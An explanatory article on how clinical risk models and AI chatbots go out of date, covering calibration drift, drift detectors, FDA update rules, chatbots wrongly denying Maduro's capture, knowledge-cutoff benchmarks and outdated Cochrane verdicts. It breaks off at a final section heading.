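Drift is easy to notice when an alert goes off twice as often, but harder in models that still rank patients correctly while their risk estimates become wrong.

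Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Researchers measure it with the c-statistic, also called AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who goes on to have the predicted event received a higher score than a patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the event.

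Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for 200 patients and a 5% risk for another 800. If 40 people in each group have the event, the model is perfectly calibrated. Ten years later, better care has halved everyone's risk, and only 20 people in each group of the same size have the event. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, is still 0.66, but each predicted risk is now double the true risk. A hospital that orders extra monitoring for anyone above 15% would order it for 200 people whose real risk is 10%.

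### Kidney injury predictions for American veterans

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) reports changes in the accuracy of seven models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The researchers built the models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the country, then tested them, without any updates, on patients from the next nine years.

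*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models for predicting kidney injury that kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with c-statistics of around 0.75 throughout. But the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overstated it by about a quarter. The real error may have been larger, because the patients were also getting older and more of them had diabetes or cancer, which could have raised the predictions while the actual rate fell.

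Overprediction also depended on the type of model. It grew over time in the regression models, which combine patients' features in a fixed formula, but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, two more flexible machine-learning methods. Davis and colleagues found that the overprediction was closely linked to the falling injury rate, while the differences between methods coincided with changes in how particular features related to injury. In a thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also tested models of death within 30 days. One kind of regression drifted about as little as the random forest in those tests, so regressions do not always drift badly.

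Van Calster and colleagues describe a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, which raised the predictions, while better care was probably keeping more of those patients alive. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so anyone who checked only that would have missed the error.

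### How a drift detector works

Davis and colleagues could look back over nine years of outcomes. A hospital needs to find out while the model is in use, which is the purpose of a drift detector. The Drift Detection Method, one of the simplest, follows a model's error rate:

1. Each time an outcome becomes known, mark the model's yes-or-no prediction as right or wrong, and update the error rate p over all n cases so far.
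2. Calculate s = √(p(1−p)/n), the typical size of chance variation in p.
3. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p + s was lowest.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, give a warning and begin saving new cases.
5. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, signal drift. The operator can then train a new model on the saved cases and start counting again.

If the best error rate so far is 0.10 after 1,000 cases, s_min is about 0.0095, the warning level is about 0.119 and the drift level is about 0.128. If the model's true error rate then suddenly doubles to 0.20, the overall rate climbs slowly because the average still includes the 1,000 earlier cases. On average, the detector would warn after about 110 more cases and signal drift after about 240.

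A longer record of good results makes the detector slower. If the same change comes after 10,000 cases, the signal takes about 640 more cases. Sliding-window methods avoid this by discarding old results. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly compares its older and newer parts. If their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the model is stable and shrinks after a change.

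Neither method suits a problem like the one in the veterans' hospitals. If a model never gives anyone a risk above 50%, its predictions always count as "no" when converted to yes or no, and its error rate is the share of patients who have the injury. As that share fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, the detector would have recorded an improvement. To catch the overprediction, a hospital would have to monitor the difference between predicted and observed risks.

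### Outcomes that arrive late and outcomes that treatment changes

Hospitals often wait for the outcomes that these detectors need. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four models in use at a large healthcare organisation. Confirming sepsis took three to 14 days, and confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. If a ward scores 20 patients a day, the 240 cases in the example above take 12 days to build up, and the last outcomes could take another two weeks to arrive. The total is nearly four weeks, about the time between Michigan's first COVID-19 patient and the pause in its alerts.

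A more basic problem is that alerts are supposed to change what happens. Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 out of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 20 of those cases. In the records, only 20% of the alerts then appear correct, when the true figure was 40%. A drift detector would count the 20 prevented cases as errors. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes this effect, in which a model's success makes it look less accurate.

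*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates how treatment prompted by a model's alerts affects its measured accuracy. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low, and the measured share of cases the model caught was about 40% too low, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might replace a model that was saving lives.

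They propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients with alerts)

In the example, the model lowered the outcome rate by 20 cases per 1,000, so its effect is −0.02, and a tenth of patients had alerts. The true share is therefore 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The model's effect is hard to estimate because this requires knowing how well the treatment works for the patients who receive it, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. Their method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

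A hospital could avoid the calculation by withholding alerts from some randomly chosen patients and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This would give an unbiased estimate, but withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on them, because patients without alerts may get worse care.

A harmful model can also appear accurate. If a model predicts poor survival for a group of patients and doctors therefore treat them less, more of them will die and the predictions will appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while doing harm, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that it is helping. Accuracy after deployment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how doctors used the predictions.

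### Monitoring the inputs instead

Outcomes take time to appear and treatment distorts them, so researchers have recently looked for signs of trouble in models' input data. Kopanitsa followed the four models for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them. The table gives each model's c-statistic and calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the model's high predictions are too high and its low predictions too low.

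| Model predicts | c-statistic: before use / first six months / later | Calibration slope: before use / first six months / later |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

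In the first two models, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, although the c-statistic had barely changed. The decline was more closely related to missing or late inputs, such as pending blood results, than to changes in the patients' age and other characteristics. A hospital can detect missing inputs immediately, without waiting for outcomes. The study covers four models in one organisation and can't establish that missing or late inputs caused the decline. If they did, retraining might be the wrong remedy, because the relationship the model had learned could still hold. The hospital would do better to get blood results into the record sooner.

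Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model of hospitalisation risk to decide how often nurses follow up chronic patients, from every six months to every two years. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, caused by a new test kit that had come into use after March. The effect on patients was small. After 18 months, nearly 10% of them would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one point. The same shift in a more influential test could have put many patients on the wrong follow-up schedule.

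It is hard to predict from a hospital's plans how a model's inputs will change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), a study of several hospitals, examined known changes in laboratory testing. Two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the researchers found no shift in the data. At another hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two other tests did shift the data. Monitoring inputs also triggers alarms about changes that don't matter, as the Clalit case shows, so someone still has to check whether the predictions have become worse.

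### Retraining, recalibration and switching off

Many hospitals and vendors could retrain a model every year, which is easy to plan and doesn't require a drift detector. But drift can happen at any time. A model retrained in January 2020 would have learned nothing about COVID-19, and its next update would have come a year later. Davis and colleagues advise against relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates, and recommend responding to periods of rapid drift. Retraining when a detector finds drift does this, but it may start late, or start because the model's alerts are preventing the outcomes it predicts.

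Retraining on those outcomes can do further damage. If most patients with alerts recover because doctors treat them, a new model may learn that such patients are at low risk. It would then stop issuing alerts for them, and they might go untreated.

Recalibration is a smaller repair that adjusts the predicted risks but keeps the model's ranking of patients. To lower an average prediction from 7.7% to 6.2%, a hospital could multiply every patient's odds of injury by 0.79, which would change a predicted risk of 20% to about 16.5%. Recalibration would probably have removed much of the error in the veterans' models, because they still ranked patients well. It would have been less useful in Michigan, where fever had become a poorer guide to sepsis.

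Even a small repair to a risk model requires patient data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 patients who have the event it predicts. At an injury rate of 6.2%, that means about 1,600 to 3,200 admissions, which a small hospital may take many months to collect.

The benefit of updating can also be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients in 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010. One more missed case per 100 patients matters, but some hospitals may reasonably judge that the money for retraining would be better spent elsewhere.

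When a change is sudden and there are not yet enough outcomes to learn from, the safest option is often to turn the model off temporarily, as Michigan did. Staff can still recognise sepsis without the software, whereas a driver without a map may have no other source of directions.

### American rules on updating medical devices

Updating a model may also require permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some medical software as a device. The FDA traditionally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change generally needs a new application. This requirement protects patients from careless changes, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

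Congress created an alternative in 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, later updates that follow it need no new application. The FDA's non-binding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

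The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used such a plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

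Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which examined a different set of devices, found plans for 28 of 168 authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. A plan permits updates, but nobody has to check whether one is needed unless the plan requires monitoring of the device.

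Some risk models fall outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law excludes certain software that gives health professionals recommendations whose basis they can independently review. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, and the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency kept many of its existing policies. But reviewing the basis for a recommendation gives little protection against drift, because a doctor can see that a patient's fever raised the score without knowing that fever should now count for less.

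Much of the monitoring therefore falls to hospitals. In a government survey, ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% of respondents didn't know. The survey doesn't show how often hospitals checked their models or whether they looked at calibration.

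### Whether clinicians can tell that a model has drifted

Clinicians sometimes distrust sepsis alerts. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes interviews and questionnaires with 21 hospital leaders at 15 American medical centres. They reported more distrust and confusion among staff about machine-learning alerts than about alerts based on simple rules. This distrust can harm patients when the alerts are good. In a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, with more than 590,000 patient encounters, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The alerts may not account for all of that difference, since staff may respond faster on less busy wards.

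The Michigan nurses did notice a change, but it was in the number of alerts, which is easy to notice on a ward. Kopanitsa's study offers a rough test of whether staff notice slower drift, because two of the models logged whether staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. Changes in this behaviour had almost no relation to the decline in calibration. If clinicians had recognised that the risk estimates were becoming less reliable, they would probably have overridden more alerts as calibration worsened.

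Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report models that begin to overpredict or underpredict risk. They also want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell people what came of their reports, which Google's automatic replies in Hickory did not do. This would help with sudden changes like the one in Michigan, but one doctor's experience is a poor guide to gradual ones. A doctor who treats 100 patients a year with a model that predicts kidney injury in 7.7% of them would expect about eight injuries. If the true rate has fallen to 6.2%, the doctor would see about six, but chance alone typically moves the number by two or three. The gap would stand out from chance only after roughly 1,000 patients, or ten years of that doctor's work. A hospital that pooled the records of ten such doctors could see it in one year.

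## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Two of them, including ChatGPT, answered that this had not happened. Anyone who had followed the morning's news could see the error, whereas doctors may need years to notice that a risk model has drifted.

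### Wired's test

Wired tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, since most people use those. It also tested Perplexity, a search service that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question". *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes the two wrong answers, which came from ChatGPT and Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".

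Claude and Google's chatbot were right about the capture, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus. Wired wrote that ChatGPT "did not course-correct", which suggests that at least one of the other two started without the news and then found it.

The failure was brief. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the problem seemed to be gone when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later. A Slashdot commenter got current answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. Marcus believes that OpenAI patched the problem and that AI companies rely on large numbers of people to make such corrections. He gives no direct evidence for this, and ChatGPT may have started searching once there was more news to find.

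### How a question reaches memory or a search

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains how a chatbot can have web search and still give an old answer. The process is roughly this:

1. The question arrives, along with the rest of the conversation.
2. Routing software estimates whether the model's trained memory is enough to answer it.
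3. If not, the system searches the web and gives the results to the model, which answers from them.
4. Otherwise the model answers from its trained weights alone.

Searching takes computing power and makes the user wait, so the services don't do it for every question. The companies don't disclose how they make the decision in step 2.

Deciding whether to search is difficult because the system has to judge whether its knowledge is out of date before seeing anything newer. A question about today's weather obviously needs a search, but a question about who governs Venezuela seems answerable from the model's training data, which contains thousands of pages naming Maduro.

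The decision is even harder when a question has a startling premise. Suppose that on an ordinary day, 49 out of 50 questions that contradict the model's memory rest on a mistake or a hoax, and one refers to a real new event. A system that denied all 50 premises without searching would be right 98% of the time. On the morning of 3 January, nearly every question about Maduro's capture referred to the real event, but the model's memory could not reveal that the proportion had changed. The operator could have detected the change from a sudden rise in questions about Venezuela, just as Google could have detected the Snow Creek collapse from the lack of drivers completing the crossing.

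Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data.

Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a conversation about American foreign policy in which the blogger mentioned Maduro's capture in passing. The chatbot replied that Maduro was in Caracas and still president, and argued the point at length. This is one person's account, but the mistake is plausible, since a passing remark looks even less like a request for news than Wired's question did.

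### Expected behaviour or a defect

Wired called the denials "expected behavior" because the model behind ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. It also quoted Marcus, who said that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff could not have prevented a correct answer. CJR blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that if a company advertises web search as a way to keep answers current, failing to search on a simple news question is "a product defect".

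The repeat test is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI could have changed the routing in the meantime. The answers from Claude and Gemini are better evidence, because those models also had knowledge cutoffs and both services answered correctly that same morning. Reporters had already published the news, so a search would have found it.

The Tow Center therefore seems right about the cause. But Wired's description could also be accurate as a prediction, since anyone who knows how the routing works would expect it to fail sometimes. A predictable failure can still be a defect, and its seriousness depends partly on what the company promised. Perplexity advertised real-time answers to any question, while OpenAI said only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask".

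Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be out of date is still useful, because a user who knows this can ask for a search. However, the Tow Center points out that users can't see or control the signals that determine how the system handles their question.

### "I have no information" and "that didn't happen"

ChatGPT's denial would have been a mistake even without any way to search. Let E be the event and N the absence of any record of it in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

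odds of E given N = prior odds of E × P(N|E) / P(N|not E)

If American forces had captured a president in 2023, thousands of articles in the training data would have mentioned it. The probability of a model having no record of such a capture would be close to zero, so a missing record would be excellent evidence that it hadn't happened. But a model whose training data ended in September 2024 would have no record of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it happened. The probability of a missing record is 1 in both cases, so the missing record doesn't change the odds that the capture took place.

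The prior odds are low because countries rarely capture each other's presidents, but a user asking why it happened is evidence that it did. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, and people were 5,000 times as likely to ask that question if the capture had really happened, the odds would rise to 1 to 2. At those made-up odds, searching is clearly better than flatly denying the capture.

Even the claim that Maduro was still in power should have included the date of the chatbots' information. If the holder of an office changes every four years on average, a 15-month-old record has about a 27% chance of being out of date. The chance was probably lower for Maduro, who had governed since 2013, but still far from zero.

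CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it contained a date. That seems too generous, since the words "as of late 2025" applied only to the claim that Maduro was president. The sentence denying the invasion was undated and false.

Unlike outdated data in Google Maps, both chatbots' denials gave users a reason to distrust accurate news reports. According to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, many images that claimed to show the captured president were forgeries. Someone who had seen one of those photos exposed as a fake could easily have taken ChatGPT's answer as confirmation that the whole story was invented.

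Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search. One disadvantage is that a user who asks about an actual hoax gets no correction. When asked about current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. The instructions also include the current date, so the model can work out how old its knowledge is. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off.

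A company can add a few pieces of missing news to a model's instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It added a notice about this to the instructions of a model with an earlier cutoff, telling the model to confirm the suspension and not deny it. This corrects the model quickly, but only on news the company has thought to include.

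### How approximate a stated cutoff is

The rule about later events depends on knowing where the model's knowledge ends. Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 at February 2025, but its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the company trained the model on data up to July 2025.

In LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues measured where models' knowledge ends by asking them about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, about seven a week, and dropped questions such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They instructed each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on 500 questions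 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers put the scores in date order and looked for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT. It divides the scores into segments so as to minimise a total cost, which in a common form is

cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's mean + β × number of breaks

Here β is a penalty that prevents the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. If 100 questions with an average score of 1.6 are followed by 100 with an average of 0.2, a break between them lowers the sum of squared distances by 98. If the average falls only to 1.5, the break lowers the sum by 0.5, and any reasonable penalty would prevent the algorithm from adding it.

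The table compares the date each developer declared, the date the model gave when asked, and the last drop that PELT found. The final column shows how often the model declined to answer questions about events after that drop.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Last measured drop | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 | 77% |
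| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 96% |

In four of the six models, knowledge declined one to seven months before the declared cutoff. Refusals complicate this measurement because a model trained to refuse to answer questions about events after a certain date will seem to lack knowledge of them, even if its training data covered them.

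Many models also have an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may mark separate phases of training. But at least 11 models from nine companies have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same week. A change in the benchmark's questions, or in a web archive that all the companies used, seems a more likely cause. The last drop is therefore a better guide to a model's cutoff than the first.

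Smaller models were also less likely to decline to answer. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller version of the Google model in the table, declined 13% of questions about events after its cutoff, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. Users of such models are more likely to get a made-up answer than a refusal.

### Outdated answers in the broadcasters' study

Public broadcasters had found similar mistakes months before the Maduro test. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries check how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists used the free versions in late May and early June 2025 and reviewed 2,709 answers to a common set of questions.

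Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of factual error. The study gives no figure for it, but 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems of some kind, so at most 20% had seriously outdated facts.

Three weeks after Leo XIV became pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in answers to at least one broadcaster. In tests by the German broadcaster DW, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier. Copilot described Portugal's 2024 election when asked about the May 2025 election, and ChatGPT and Gemini each treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility.

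Free ChatGPT defaulted to GPT-4o at the time, whose knowledge ends in October 2023 according to LLMLagBench. Francis, Scholz and Stoltenberg all held their offices that month, and Trump had not yet been re-elected. This is good evidence that the answers were outdated, since invented names would rarely match the previous officeholder.

Searching did not always prevent the mistake. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same response. Other errors came from old pages the search found.

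Gemini gave a denial similar to ChatGPT's about Maduro. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered in Finnish that they had not, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. A Portuguese broadcaster got a very similar answer. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. They launched in June 2024, the month when Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge ends according to LLMLagBench, so the model's training data may have covered the mission but not what went wrong.

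The journalists had asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which should have encouraged searching. People who ask a question without that instruction might get outdated answers more often.

The assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. In LLMLagBench, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after their cutoffs. The comparison is rough, because the assistants the broadcasters tested could search and many of the questions were about older matters. But it suggests that these models can often decline when instructed to, and that the companies had set up their products to answer anyway.

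### People who act on an outdated answer

Wired, the Tow Center and the broadcasters tested chatbots' answers but did not follow anyone who acted on them. People who rely on chatbots could still be misled. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer group Which?, reports that more than half of 4,189 British adults surveyed in September 2025 used AI to search the web. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

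The blogger who argued about Maduro already knew the answer, unlike most travellers who ask whether a country requires a visa. If a country changes its entry rules every ten years on average, a rule that is 15 months old has about a 12% chance of being out of date. If being turned away at the airport costs £800, the expected loss from relying on the old rule is about £94, far more than five minutes on the government's website is worth to most people.

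A traveller who has been turned away may still be unable to tell whether the chatbot gave an outdated rule or made one up. They can check by looking for an earlier version of the rule that matches the answer. This works well for a visa fee of an unusual amount, but badly for opening hours. Many museums close at 5 p.m., so an invented closing time will often match an old timetable by chance. If the answer doesn't include a source, it is then as plausible that the chatbot made up the time as that it gave an old one.

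Some chatbot errors look like outdated knowledge but have another cause. When Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, ChatGPT gave advice without noticing that the allowance is £20,000. The limit had never been £25,000, so the answer wasn't based on an old rule. ChatGPT had accepted a false premise from the user, whereas in the Maduro test it rejected a true one. Making it more trusting would have helped on 3 January but done harm in the ISA case, while looking up the fact would have helped in both.

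### Fresh news in late 2026

Chatbots now have more recent training knowledge. Stuff, a technology magazine, reported in 2026 that the training knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended on 1 December 2025. Newer models have cutoffs further into 2026. With a later cutoff, a chatbot names fewer former officeholders as current, but it still lacks the day's news, which always comes after the cutoff. Stuff calls web search "a patch rather than a fix" because it helps only when the system uses it.

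Recent tests have mostly looked at whether chatbots repeat false stories. In August 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, however, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims then circulating online, both before and after it published its fact-checks. Old training data is a poor explanation for the later failures, since the corrections were already online.

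Neither test measured how often a chatbot denies an event that has just happened. A model that treats every surprising claim as false would do well on a set of hoaxes but would answer Wired's question incorrectly. A fair test would mix hoaxes with true surprising claims and would have to include events only a few hours old, because ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro seems to have lasted less than a day.

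## Outdated medical evidence in language models

Medical advice can change without making the news. Much of it rests on systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the studies on a question and weigh the results together. The best known come from Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new trials appear and sometimes reaches a different conclusion.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, give the example of children who keep getting urinary tract infections. In 2011, Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent new infections, and they called for large, well-designed trials. In 2019, they concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and bacteria may become resistant. The drugs presumably worked much the same way in both years, but the 2011 statement about the evidence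 was true when it was written and false by 2019.

Medical conclusions can also become less certain. In 2014, reviewers concluded that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies and strongly supported a change in practice. In the 2023 update, reviewers rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty and called for more trials. It is debatable whether the 2014 conclusion was correct at the time or already too confident.

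### How the researchers found 512 changed verdicts

Vladika and colleagues built two sets of questions from Cochrane's reviews:

1. They downloaded the summaries of all Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 from PubMed, a database of medical publications.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". This produced 16,501 questions, called MedRevQA.
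3. They grouped reviews of the same question. Of the 16,501 reviews, 12,122 had never had an update, and the other 4,379 formed 1,535 groups.
4. They kept the 512 groups in which the verdict had changed, and recorded the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one. This smaller set is MedChangeQA.

A physician and one of the researchers checked 100 random items and found 92% of the labels correct. With 8% of labels wrong, up to 15% of comparisons between two labels for the same question could show a false change. The two annotators therefore checked and corrected the labels of all 512 changed questions by hand. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer.

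### Scoring answers against old and new verdicts

The researchers gave eight models each question without any documents and asked for one of the three labels. They scored the answers against both the old verdicts and the new ones. A model that scores higher against the old verdicts is probably relying on outdated knowledge.

The score is the F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of questions with that label that the model finds):

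F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten verdicts have changed, four from "supported" to another label and six from another label to "supported". A model answers "supported" to five of the questions, three from the first group and two from the second. Against the old verdicts, its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so its F1 is 0.67. Against the new verdicts, its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/6, so its F1 is 0.36. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for the three labels and multiplied the result by 100.

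| Model | Score against old verdicts | Score against new verdicts | Difference | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
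| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

The differences here come from subtracting the two scores. Vladika and colleagues print +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which do not match their own scores. The last two models in the table had extra training on medical papers, but this did not make them clearly more current.

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but the scores do not firmly support that conclusion. Random guessing would score about 33 against either set of verdicts, and most models did little better. The difference between a model's scores on the new and old verdicts also depends on its answering habits. A model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the new set, where that verdict is more common, and so would appear up to date. One that always answered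 "not enough information" would score 5.2 points lower on the new set. Only Llama's difference lies outside that range.

The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that references to old studies were the most common reason for a wrong label. Mistral, for example, cited the 2014 Cochrane review to support giving probiotics to premature babies. Not every wrong answer matched an older verdict. When asked whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take malaria drugs where malaria is common, Llama answered that this was not recommended, but Cochrane's verdict was "not enough information" in 2006 and "supported" in 2019.

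### Why training text can favour the older verdict

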